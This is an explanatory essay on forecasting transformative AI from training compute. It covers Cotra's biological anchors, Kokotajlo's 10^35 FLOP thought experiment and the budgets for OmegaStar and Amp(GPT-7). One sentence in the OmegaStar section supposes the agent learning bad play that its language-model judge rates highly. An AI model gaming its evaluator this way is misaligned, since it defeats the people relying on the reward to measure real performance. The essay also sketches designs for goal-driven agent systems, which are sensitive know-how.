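# What 10^35 FLOP of training could build: reasoning about AI timelines from concrete scenarios

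## Training compute, transformative AI and Cotra's 2020 estimate

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. Some forecasters treat computing power as the most important input. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, and then the year in which somebody could pay for it. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Half a year later, in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) made her central quantity concrete by asking what people could build with the methods of 2020 and about 10^35 operations of training. His answer convinced him that she had put too little probability on small amounts of computation being enough.

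### FLOP, orders of magnitude and training compute

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A neural network has parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training improves the output by making small, repeated changes to the parameters, which takes a very large number of FLOP. That total is the model's training compute. FLOP per second is a measure of speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) performs 10^24 FLOP.

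GPT-3, for example, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training a network of this type takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 took 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra treats it as the most compute-intensive training run of 2019 and estimates that it cost around $1 million.

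An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Going from 10^23 to 10^35 FLOP is an increase of twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price that Cotra calls optimistic for 2020, a run of 10^35 FLOP would have cost 10^18 dollars, roughly ten thousand times the world's annual output. The 10^35 figure is of interest only because computing gets cheaper and algorithms get better.

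### What "transformative" means

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra quantified this as economic growth ten times as fast, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She explained that Open Philanthropy defined TAI only by its effects to avoid arguments about whether a machine can love, or whether the change would come from one unified program or from many.

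This is too abstract for a calculation, so Cotra narrows the target to a single trained model whose copies, put to work everywhere, would speed up growth that much. She pictures a virtual human, a program that can do what a remote worker can do, about as well and as cheaply. She thinks this would be enough, and that something slightly less capable might be too.

Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, forecasts a different category, which he calls "APS-AI". It covers systems with advanced capability, agentic planning (they make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals) and strategic awareness (their plans take account of what holding power would allow them to do). Unlike TAI, which is defined by its effect on the world, APS-AI is defined by a system's properties. A large collection of narrow tools might speed up growth tenfold without any of them making plans, and a capable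 planner might exist for some time before anyone deployed it widely. Carlsmith's probabilities for APS-AI therefore do not convert directly into probabilities of TAI.

### The compute requirement and its anchors

Most of Cotra's report is about the compute requirement, which is the training compute needed to produce transformative AI using only the algorithms and ideas of 2020. She allows researchers a few years to work out the details of the run. Nobody knows the compute requirement, so she gives a probability distribution over it, which she told Filan spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

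Cotra turns to biology to narrow this wide range. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she asks how much computation it took to produce one. There are several ways to count this, and they give very different answers. She keeps six of them, which she calls anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. If the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, this comes to the 10^24 FLOP of the example above, only ten times AlphaStar's training compute. Cotra moves the centre of this anchor up to about 10^27 FLOP because existing models need far more data than a child does, and because human artefacts tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor, the highest, is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons,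 about 10^41 FLOP.

Between these lie three neural network anchors, which carry most of the weight. They start from the size of the model and ask what it would cost to train one that big, given how data requirements have grown with size so far. Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second (for text, three or four words). Cotra's central value for F is 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expects human designs to be somewhat less efficient than natural ones. P is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters. In a worked example, she uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, which gives about 6.5 × 10^14 data points for a model of this size.

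The remaining term, H, is the effective horizon length, which Cotra names as her biggest source of uncertainty. It is the length of one data point, or how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model that predicts the next word can be scored immediately, but a StarCraft player may have to finish a ten-minute game. In evolution, an animal had to live for months or years before it was clear whether it would reproduce. Each data point requires computation in proportion to its length, so going from one second to one year multiplies the computation by tens of millions.

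Cotra sees a reason to expect long horizons. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and natural selection seems to have produced that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years. But researchers also have ways to avoid long horizons. They can train a model to imitate experts, or have people reward individual steps that tend to lead to good results later, and skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones. Cotra splits the range into short horizons (1 to 1,000 subjective seconds), medium ones (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long ones (about 9 hours to 32 years). With a medium horizon of 8.8 hours and the central values above, the formula gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra lets every input vary and reports a median of 3 × 10^34 for this anchor, which is a small difference given the width of the distributions.

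The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing power and the long horizon but assumes a model with about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. With far fewer parameters, the model needs far fewer data points for training. Cotra gives this anchor little weight as a literal design because nobody builds networks that do millions of operations per parameter, but she finds it somewhat plausible as a guide to how much of the training has to be long-horizon.

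Before combining the anchors, Cotra lowers the probability she gives to small compute requirements. If 10^24 FLOP were enough to train a transformative model, she reasons, some company would already have done it and made a fortune. She therefore gives almost no probability to requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduces the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of the range. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to about 10^28 FLOP. The short-horizon anchor loses about 10% of its probability, and the others hardly change.

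| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
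| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All ancestral nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement exceeds every anchor | none given | 10% |

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a guide to Cotra's report that swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. The report itself has 20% for short and 15% for long, and Marius's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* lists the same weights among Cotra's 2020 best guesses.

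Cotra told Filan that assigning weights to the anchors was the most subjective part of the exercise and that nearly all the criticism she received was about the weights. Some people were convinced that the compute implied by the lifetime anchor would be enough, while others were convinced that nothing less than the evolution anchor's compute would be. As a check, she gave all six anchors equal weight. This hardly moved the median, but it changed the chance of TAI within five or ten years a good deal.

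The weighted anchors add up to a single distribution with its median near 10^35 FLOP. The table shows roughly why. If each anchor's whole weight lay at its median, the running total down the table would be 5%, 25%, 35% and then 65%, passing 50% at the medium-horizon anchor. The real distributions are broad and overlap, so the actual total rises more gradually.

This kind of running total is a cumulative probability, meaning the probability that the requirement is at or below a given amount. "50% by 10^35 FLOP" means that Cotra thought it as likely as not that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough. The 50% includes all the probability she gives to much smaller amounts, such as 10^28 or 10^31, so it does not mean that the requirement is probably close to 10^35. Kokotajlo disagrees with her about this one figure, which he would raise to 90%.

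### From a requirement to a date

Cotra uses three forecasts, summarised by Epoch AI, to convert FLOP requirements into dates. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms halve the FLOP required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

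A rough calculation for 2050 combines these factors. Over thirty years, the price of computation halves twelve times, which raises the FLOP per dollar from 10^17 to about 4 × 10^20. If the American economy grows at 3% a year from its 2020 size of about $21 trillion, 1% of it will be around $500 billion in 2050. Spending on the largest run, starting from $1 billion in 2025, would have reached this ceiling by the early 2040s. The largest run of 2050 would therefore use about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, well short of 10^35. But if the compute requirement halves every three years, the algorithms of 2050 will be about a thousand times as efficient as those of 2020, and the run will be worth 2 × 10^35 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. This last figure is the run's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

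The sum is so close to Cotra's median partly by luck, because it uses one value for each rate and ignores the limits on algorithmic progress. Her own model uses the whole distribution. According to Epoch AI, it gives about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The probability for 2100 is well below 100% partly because she assumes that TAI will not arrive this century if the requirement exceeds every anchor. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her dates earlier and gave her 2020 position as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

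In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the September 2020 post releasing the report, Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to pass the graphs around. Her forecasting model estimates when someone could afford the computation for a single transformative model. She told Filan that TAI itself might come later, if suitable data and training environments were missing, or earlier, if a set of specialised systems had a transformative effect first.

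## The thought experiment: fix 10^35 FLOP and ask what could be built

Kokotajlo published *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* on 1 March 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk. He asks the reader to imagine that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes all computers, including students' laptops, twelve orders of magnitude (a trillion times) faster. The deep learning boom of the next five years still happens, but on a far larger scale. DeepMind trains its StarCraft player with 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23, and OpenAI does the same with its language model. Smaller projects in universities and companies each use 10^32 FLOP instead of about 10^20.

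After publication, Kokotajlo added that memory, bandwidth and every other computing resource grow by the same factor. His scenarios depend on this, since one of the systems has 10^17 parameters, which would fill 200 million gigabytes at two bytes each, and a fast processor is no use if it spends its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. The thought experiment doesn't add any data, researchers or years.

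Kokotajlo meant the thought experiment to help readers judge how likely it is that less computation than 10^35 FLOP would be enough, not to forecast what will happen. In *Review of fun with 12 ooms of compute*, an assessment in the style of a peer review, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret (2021) took the argument to depend on people reaching 10^35 FLOP soon. They objected that bandwidth in particular grows much more slowly than processing speed. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect anyone to get close to 10^35 FLOP soon.

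### The two questions

Question One is "In this hypothetical, what sorts of things could AI projects build?" Kokotajlo's answers are OmegaStar (a game-playing network the size of a human brain), Amp(GPT-7) (a giant language model whose copies work together like a bureaucracy), Crystal Nights (simulated evolution), Skunkworks (automated engineering design) and Neuromorph (a rough simulation of a brain). He says he is not an AI scientist and expects to have overestimated some things and underestimated others.

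Question Two is "In this hypothetical, what's the probability that TAI appears by end of 2020?" Kokotajlo means the year 2020, not the decade. The answer stands in for the probability that the compute requirement is 10^35 FLOP or less, so the reader can put it into Cotra's model. He asks readers to ignore reasons for doubt that have nothing to do with how much computation it takes to train a transformative system. For example, so much computation might make people take AI safety more seriously, they might never bother to develop methods for splitting work across many processors, or the fairy's visit might convince them that they live in a simulation.

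Even so, Question Two doesn't match the compute requirement exactly. The requirement concerns the training of one model, whereas in the fairy's world thousands of groups have enormous computers and use them for everything, including experiments, simulations and running finished models in huge numbers. All this activity together might lead to TAI even if no single training run of 10^35 FLOP would have done so, which makes a yes more likely. The deadline makes a yes less likely, because a technique invented in the spring of 2020 counts as 2020 knowledge, but people have only a few months to use it. Kokotajlo treats the two probabilities as the same. That seems fine for telling 50% from 90%, though I would not read much into a gap of five or ten points between two people's answers.

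### From a system's price to a budget's best use

Kokotajlo fixes the amount of computation and looks for the best use of it, whereas Cotra starts from a system, such as a brain-sized network, and works out how much computation it would take to train.

One reviewer in the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* valued the post chiefly for this reversal, but found the five examples much less convincing because they describe what goes into each system and not what comes out. The reviewer argued for asking both questions because estimating how much computation a system needs tacitly assumes that the system is a reasonable use of that much computation. There may be an easier way to get the same result, or a better version that needs no more computation. These alternatives are much easier to notice when the budget is fixed than when the system is.

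Cotra's long-horizon anchor, for example, has a median of 10^38 FLOP, while the short-horizon anchor has a median of 10^31. Somebody with 10^38 FLOP could train ten million short-horizon models instead. They could vary the design each time and keep the best, or use some of the compute to test whether skills from short tasks carry over to long ones. It would be odd to put all of it into a single long-horizon run without exploring these options first.

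If a design that uses C FLOP works, the compute requirement is at most C, and it may be lower because a design that uses less may also work. For the requirement to be above 10^35 FLOP, every design that uses 10^35 FLOP or less has to fail, including the ones nobody has thought of. The probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough therefore can't be lower than the probability that the most promising of these designs works, and adding designs to the list can only raise it. Kokotajlo relies on this when he says there are probably more research programmes he hasn't thought of.

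The reviewer adds that someone who works backwards by asking what could cause TAI tends to see each cause only as a route to TAI, although a trillionfold increase in computing power would have many other effects. Some of these might matter for the answer. For instance, better simulations could lead to better chips, even if nobody had set out to build a general intelligence.

### Scenarios compared with a simulated distribution

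Anyone can inspect each step of Cotra's method. To estimate how many parameters a transformative network would have, she starts with the 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter that typical networks perform each time they process an input. She then estimates how many inputs per second a model would have to process to keep up with a person. People read about four words a second and react within a tenth to a quarter of a second, and a synapse in the brain fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second, so she settles on 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second would then need between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters, and she centres her distribution on 3 × 10^14.

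A critic who thinks one of these numbers is wrong can change it and see how the result changes. Cotra's program samples the inputs from their distributions, calculates the training compute, and repeats this many times to build a distribution for each anchor.

The simulation is less informative about what the resulting model would do, or why a network with about as much processing power as a brain should have abilities like a brain's. The anchors also support one another less than they may seem to, because five of the six use the same estimate of the brain's computation, so comparing the anchors wouldn't reveal an error in it. If this estimate is ten times too low, correcting it raises the lifetime and genome anchors by a factor of ten. The three neural network anchors go up by more, because Cotra derives the number of parameters from the processing power, and more parameters need more data.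 With the exponent of 0.8 from her worked example, they go up by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. Only the evolution anchor stays roughly the same, because most of its computation comes from animals with tiny nervous systems.

Kokotajlo gives each system in his scenarios a size, a training procedure and a budget, so a critic can point to the step that would fail, as he hoped readers would. But his post has no equivalent of Cotra's formula. Readers have to judge for themselves what a system of that size could do, and then give a single number. Carlsmith, who tried the exercise and gave his own probabilities, worried that he lacked a strong model of how computation turns into concrete results.

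He was also worried about correlation between the routes, which can have a large effect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five systems each have a 60% chance of being transformative. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.4^5, or about 1%, so the answer to Question Two is about 99%. Now suppose that all five depend on one assumption, such as that learning methods of the 2020 kind keep getting better with scale, and that this assumption has an 80% chance of being true. If it is true, each system has an independent 75% chance, and if it is false, none of them works. Each system still has a 60% chance overall, but the probability that at least one works is now just under 80%.

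| | Chance for each system | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 60% | 99% |
| One shared assumption, 80% likely to hold | 60% | 80% |

So the number of scenarios matters less than how different their weak points are. Kokotajlo later named one that two of his systems share. If the smooth improvement of language models with size levelled off, Amp(GPT-7) probably wouldn't work, and neither would OmegaStar. He thought the other three would be affected less. Simulated evolution and brain simulation at least start from different ideas, though they also depend on some form of learning working at a large scale.

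Cotra avoids this kind of double counting because she treats her anchors as rival estimates of one quantity and takes a weighted average, which can't exceed the highest estimate however many anchors she adds. Kokotajlo asks whether at least one of several projects would succeed, so each project he adds raises the probability. He therefore has to consider causes of failure that the projects share, which Cotra doesn't need to do at this step.

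In practice, he uses both methods. He uses the scenarios to estimate one point on the curve, the probability at 10^35 FLOP, and takes most of the rest from Cotra, including her forecasts of prices and spending.

### What "2020 algorithms" allows

Both ask about a world with the ideas of 2020 and far more computation. Kokotajlo clearly lets researchers do more than make GPT-3 or AlphaStar larger. Crystal Nights and Neuromorph are not enlarged copies of either, and he asks the reader to picture the best version of each of his five systems, made by experts who have already practised on smaller ones.

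In a later report for Open Philanthropy that extends Cotra's framework to the speed of AI progress, Tom Davidson gives experts from 2020 about two to five years to experiment with the new quantity of computation and design a training run. Kokotajlo's story allows five years, the top of this range, but starts in 2016. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017, so his researchers would have had about three years to get used to transformers.

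Carlsmith complained that "today's techniques" is ambiguous. It could exclude only new breakthroughs, or it could also exclude the everyday work of getting things to run, building on small results, collecting data, and recruiting researchers and funders. He added that this work would matter more in the real world than in the story, because much of the increase in compute would come from companies becoming willing to pay for gigantic training runs, rather than from a fairy speeding up everyone's computer. In some scenarios, companies wouldn't see the impressive results that justify the spending until they had already spent a lot. He took five percentage points off his probability for 2030 to allow for such delays.

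I think Carlsmith is right about this, and the point mainly affects dates. Researchers in the fairy's world practise with enormous computers for five years, but in ours the first company to reach a new level of training compute has no experience at that level. It may therefore be able to afford enough computation some time before it knows how to use it.

Using computers to search for better algorithms raises another ambiguity. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, commented that besides training bigger networks, so much computation could go into meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, and into automated searches for better network designs. Features that networks learn have turned out better than features that people design by hand, and he expected the same to happen eventually with learning algorithms. He thought there was about a 15% chance that the methods of the time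 were already close to the best possible.

An algorithm found in this way still counts as a 2020 algorithm on Kokotajlo's usage, as long as the computation for the search comes out of the 10^35 FLOP. Crystal Nights is itself a search for something that existing designs might lack. Researchers knew the search methods in 2020, even if nobody knew what they would find. "2020 algorithms" thus restricts only what the researchers start with. A reader who considers only enlarged versions of GPT-3 may give a much lower answer to Question Two without disagreeing with Kokotajlo about anything else.

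A commenter raised a more basic problem below an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk who rejects forecasting from biological anchors. The commenter asked what it means to say that TAI needs a certain number of 2020 FLOP if it may be impossible to build with 2020 algorithms without an astronomical amount. Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 would probably be enough and referred to his scenarios. The commenter pointed out that they had asked what the claim meant, not how much compute it would take. They understood the principle of Cotra's report but saw no reason to believe the neural network anchors. In their view, a brain-sized network with modern algorithms might not perform like a brain, and future algorithms might have completely different compute requirements.

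Kokotajlo then separated three issues. He thought that his post and Cotra's report explained what the quantity means. He repeated that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and noted that Cotra gave this a 50% chance. He agreed that the neural network anchors don't deserve so much weight, but still considered them reasonable to include.

I find his answer about meaning sufficient. We can imagine giving the experts of 2020 more and more computation until they succeed. "An astronomical amount" is a good answer to how much they would need, and it counts toward the probability that the requirement is above 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo argues in the original post that some amount must be enough, since neural networks can in principle approximate any function and researchers can always search for the right design. The dispute is over whether a "large but not too large" amount would be enough, and he proposes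 10^35 FLOP as the dividing line.

The remark about future algorithms is harder to answer. To get a date, Cotra divides the compute requirement by a factor that grows as algorithms improve. This works well if a new algorithm reduces compute by the same proportion on every task. But suppose the compute used by the old algorithm grows with the square of a task's difficulty, while the compute used by the new one grows in proportion to it. The new algorithm would then use a thousand times less compute on a task of difficulty 1,000, and a million times less on a task of difficulty a million. Measurements on the tasks of 2020 would be a poor guide to the saving on a transformative system. The compute requirement would still have a meaning, but it would be much less useful for predicting when TAI will arrive.

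### Why twelve orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo chose 10^35 FLOP mainly because it is Cotra's median. He estimated this by measuring the graph in her report with a ruler, and said he would be surprised if her true probability at 10^35 FLOP was below 45% or above 55%. A reader who accepts her distribution should therefore be undecided about Question Two, and anyone who feels strongly either way disagrees with her.

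It was also the disagreement that mattered most to him. While reading her report he had started writing up several objections, but he noticed that most of them hardly changed the conclusion. For example, he thought she was too pessimistic about the price of computation. But when he changed her spreadsheet so that prices kept falling at the older, faster rate, her median only moved from about 2050 to about 2045. So he dropped the other objections and wrote about this one.

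He had another reason for not choosing a smaller number. He told the reviewer who had praised the reversal that he already felt "a bit iffy" about sketching designs for general AI on the internet. He thought he could have made much the same point with six extra orders of magnitude, though not with three. Choosing twelve made his post somewhat less like a list of ideas for building such a system soon.

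The post doesn't explain why it uses twelve orders of magnitude, which affects how much a reader should learn from it. Kokotajlo admitted in the discussion below *Review of fun with 12 ooms of compute* that the choice looks suspicious. If he could have argued for six, he presumably would have, so the choice is some evidence that six isn't enough. He told Shimi that he had good reasons and was happy to share them. Shimi replied that they should have been in the post, to prevent this conclusion. Wanting to keep the designs far out of reach is a believable motive, and it makes the choice less telling. But it doesn't replace the missing argument, because nobody can check the scenarios for 10^29 FLOP that he decided not to publish.

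Kokotajlo suggests debating a different number when everyone in a group agrees on whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough. If they all believe it would be, he recommends 10^29, roughly the amount at which he expected an enlarged GPT to predict text better than people. If they all doubt it, he suggests 10^41, Cotra's estimate for repeating evolution without any shortcuts.

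## OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7): enlarging game-playing and language models

Kokotajlo based two of his five systems, OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), on the large training runs that produced AlphaStar and GPT-3. His *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* gives a budget for each system, and both budgets contain mistakes. Most hardly matter next to a trillionfold increase in compute, but one, about the length of a call to the language model, changes Amp(GPT-7) a good deal.

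### OmegaStar's design and budget

AlphaStar has about 10^8 parameters. Kokotajlo compares parameters with synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and by that measure AlphaStar is a tenth the size of a honeybee's brain. He thinks it also played somewhat like an insect. It relied more on learned habits than on long-term planning, and opponents could occasionally trick it into repeating the same stupid move. Making it 10^7 times larger gives 10^15 parameters, roughly as many as a human brain has synapses.

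The larger network plays as much StarCraft as AlphaStar did. Each step costs 10^7 times as much, so the training compute for StarCraft rises from 10^23 to 10^30 FLOP. Kokotajlo treats this as the most it would take to match AlphaStar, because larger models tend to need less data to reach the same performance. He then adds the other games on Steam, an online shop that sold about 30,000 of them, and gives each one the same amount of play:

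10^30 FLOP per game × 30,000 games = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

He puts the cost at 10^34 FLOP and calls it 10% of the budget. It is actually 30%, which leaves 7 × 10^34 FLOP.

A network that learns a new task often loses skills it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. OmegaStar therefore plays each game briefly and keeps rotating through the whole library. Kokotajlo hopes a network this large would start to learn general skills that work in many games, instead of a separate way of playing each one.

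The remaining compute is available for other kinds of training, though Kokotajlo ran out of ideas before using all of it. OmegaStar is trained to predict the next word of internet text, fill in hidden words and pieces of images, and predict how videos continue. It also chats with billions of people and is trained to keep them engaged.

Kokotajlo expects word prediction to take up very little of the budget, since a brain-sized transformer would reach human level at it with about 10^30 FLOP. That figure comes from an extrapolation by the essayist Gwern Branwen, which Lukas Finnveden questioned in a comment on Kokotajlo's draft. Branwen had started from GPT-3's score on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and assumed that LAMBADA scores would improve only as fast as word prediction in general. Finnveden found this odd because they were improving much faster. He thought that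 about 10^27 FLOP might be enough to match paid human test-takers on the benchmarks most like word prediction if progress on them continued at the same rate. If progress slowed to the general rate, reaching human level on LAMBADA would take about 10^30 FLOP. Both amounts are tiny compared with 7 × 10^34 FLOP.

It is less clear whether OmegaStar would play enough to make use of its size. A larger network needs less data to reach a given level of performance, but more data to benefit fully from its extra parameters. Cotra's formula, 1,700 × P^0.8, gives about 4 × 10^9 data points for AlphaStar's 10^8 parameters and 1.7 × 10^15 for OmegaStar's 10^15. DeepMind reported in January 2019 that each AlphaStar agent had played for up to 200 years, or 6 × 10^9 seconds. If one second is one data point, AlphaStar had about as much data as the formula requires. OmegaStar would have 30,000 times as much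 play, about 1.9 × 10^14 seconds, which is a ninth of what the formula requires.

This comparison is generous, since one second is the shortest horizon that Cotra considers. If a data point is a whole ten-minute match, AlphaStar had hundreds of times too little data, yet it reached the top league, partly because it began by imitating recordings of human players. A ninefold shortfall therefore doesn't seem enough to make OmegaStar fail, especially as text and video could supply some of the missing data.

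### Rewards for thousands of games

DeepMind trained AlphaStar mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its parameters to make the actions that led to reward more likely. StarCraft suits this method because every match has a winner and the training program can read the result directly. AlphaStar could also play against copies of itself, so its opponents improved as it did.

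Many of the games on Steam have neither advantage. Some have no score, and others tell a story that the player finishes once. Where there is a score, it may appear only as an image on the screen. Somebody would have to decide what counts as doing well in each game and write a program to measure it. Kokotajlo later wrote that he could have argued from AlphaStar being superhuman at StarCraft to OmegaStar being superhuman at all games. That argument requires a good reward for every game. It also overstates AlphaStar's results, since the final version ranked above 99.8% of rated human players but could still lose to the best.

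One way around the problem is to generate the games together with their rewards. DeepMind did this in 2021 with XLand, a simulated world in which a program produces both the landscape and the rules for winning. Its agents played about 700,000 different games and learned general habits, such as experimenting with objects, that helped in some new games. This solves the reward problem with computation, which the Compute Fairy provides. But all of the games involve moving around and handling simple objects, so they vary less than one might expect of 700,000 games.

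Another way is to imitate players, which requires no reward. DeepMind's Gato (2022), the closest early relative of OmegaStar, is a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. It learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a real robot arm, from recordings of expert behaviour. It scored more than half as well as the expert on about 450 of them. Training on many tasks helped Gato learn some new ones from fewer examples, but did not help with the Atari game Boxing.

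NitroGen, which researchers at NVIDIA and several universities released in December 2025, applies the same idea to commercial games. Some players publish videos with a picture of their controller in the corner, and the researchers recovered the button presses from these pictures. This gave them 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. After brief training on a new game, NitroGen completed up to 52% more tasks than a model trained from scratch, so some skills carry over between ordinary games, as Kokotajlo hoped. However, human recordings alone could not supply enough data for OmegaStar, which would play for 30,000 × 200 years, or six million years, while NitroGen's training data amounts to under five years of play.

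A third approach uses a language model as the judge. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (November 2025) uses a version of the Gemini language model to control a character in three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and pressing keys. After learning from human players, it practises by itself. Gemini sets the tasks and estimates how well the agent did, so no one has to write a reward function for each game. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in games that were new to it, though DeepMind reported that it still struggled with very long tasks and had a short memory. This approach seems the most promising for OmegaStar, which could learn to judge play from the text and video in its training. However, its reward would be only as good as its judgement, and in millions of years of practice it would have plenty of time to find bad ways of playing that the judge rates highly.

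Some of the people Kokotajlo consulted worried instead that a larger reinforcement learner might be worse than a small one. In a network with many layers, the signal used to adjust the early layers can shrink to almost nothing as it passes back through the network, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. Kokotajlo was confident that larger transformers learn from less data. He was less sure that this holds for AlphaStar's design, which combines several types of network, but everyone he asked agreed that it probably does.

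Developers have since avoided much of this difficulty by changing the order of training. They first train a large network to predict text and images, where every word or pixel provides a correction, and then use reinforcement learning, where a whole match may provide a single win or loss. SIMA 2 was trained in this order. Kokotajlo introduces OmegaStar as a player of games and adds prediction to use up the remaining compute, so a team following later practice would reverse his sequence. The ideas needed to do this were already available in 2020, and AlphaStar had taken a small step in that direction by imitating human players early in its training.

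### Amp(GPT-7): one model and many calls to it

Amp(GPT-7) begins with a transformer, GPT-7, which has 10^17 parameters and trains on 10^17 tokens of text, audio and video. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes

6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP

Kokotajlo again gives 10^34, but training would use 60% of the budget.

The public then writes a library of functions. Each function is a prompt that makes GPT-7 perform one kind of task, such as breaking a vague question into concrete ones, making a plan, choosing the most plausible item on a list, or scoring a text for accuracy. Some functions let it search the web, click on part of a page, or train a new copy of itself on chosen data. Further training on this library teaches GPT-7 to use the functions and write new ones.

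The next step is functions that call other functions. In Kokotajlo's example, a fact-checking function divides an article into paragraphs, extracts the claims, writes a search query for each and compares the claims with the results. An article-writing function can call the fact-checker as one of its steps. Kokotajlo calls a large structure of these calls a bureaucracy, because each call does a small job and passes on the result. The most advanced one would run continuously as an agent, taking in news, writing notes for itself, and making and carrying out plans. A text file would state its goals.

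Finally, an evolutionary search improves the bureaucracies. It runs 50,000 of them for 10^8 calls each, copies the ones that performed best with some variation, and repeats this for 50,000 generations. If a call corresponds to one second of thought, each bureaucracy runs for about three years. Kokotajlo's calculation is

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 × 10^17 × 6 = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

This exceeds the whole budget even before adding training. A commenter pointed out that the 6 should be 2. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process a token and another four to work out how each parameter should change. The search runs GPT-7 without changing its parameters, so it needs only the first two. Kokotajlo accepted the correction, which reduces the search to 5 × 10^34 FLOP. Training and search together then take 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP, close enough to the budget for a sketch like this.

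The same commenter noticed a larger problem. The calculation counts only one token per call, but each call involves processing instructions and generating an answer. A simple function might use up to about a thousand tokens, the order of magnitude of GPT-3's limit, and a function built from other functions uses more.

| Cost in FLOP | As Kokotajlo published it | With 2 operations per parameter | With 1,000 tokens per call as well |
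|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 1.5 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^34 | 5 × 10^37 |
| Search plus training | 2.1 × 10^35 | 1.1 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^37 |

At a thousand tokens per call, 50,000 generations of GPT-7 bureaucracies would take 500 times the whole compute budget. The project still does not look hopeless, because the search could be shortened or run on a smaller model. Training leaves 4 × 10^34 FLOP, enough for GPT-7 to process 2 × 10^17 tokens, or 2 × 10^14 calls. That allows about 1,400 bureaucracies over 1,400 generations, with each bureaucracy still running for 10^8 calls. Alternatively, the search could use a model with 10^14 parameters, a thousand times smaller than GPT-7 but still almost 600 times larger than GPT-3. This would bring Kokotajlo's original search back to 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

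### How far the loss would fall

Kokotajlo's main evidence that GPT-7 would be much better than GPT-3 is a forecast of its loss, which is its average prediction error. The error on each token of a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A loss of 0 would mean perfect prediction, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%. Kokotajlo expects GPT-7 to have about a quarter of GPT-3's loss. Since GPT-3 had about half the loss of GPT-1, he asks readers to imagine an improvement twice as large as the one from GPT-1 to GPT-3.

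The forecast follows from the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. For training that divides compute efficiently between parameters and data, they found

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.76. GPT-7 would use 7 × 10^14, which gives 0.48, or 27% of GPT-3's loss.

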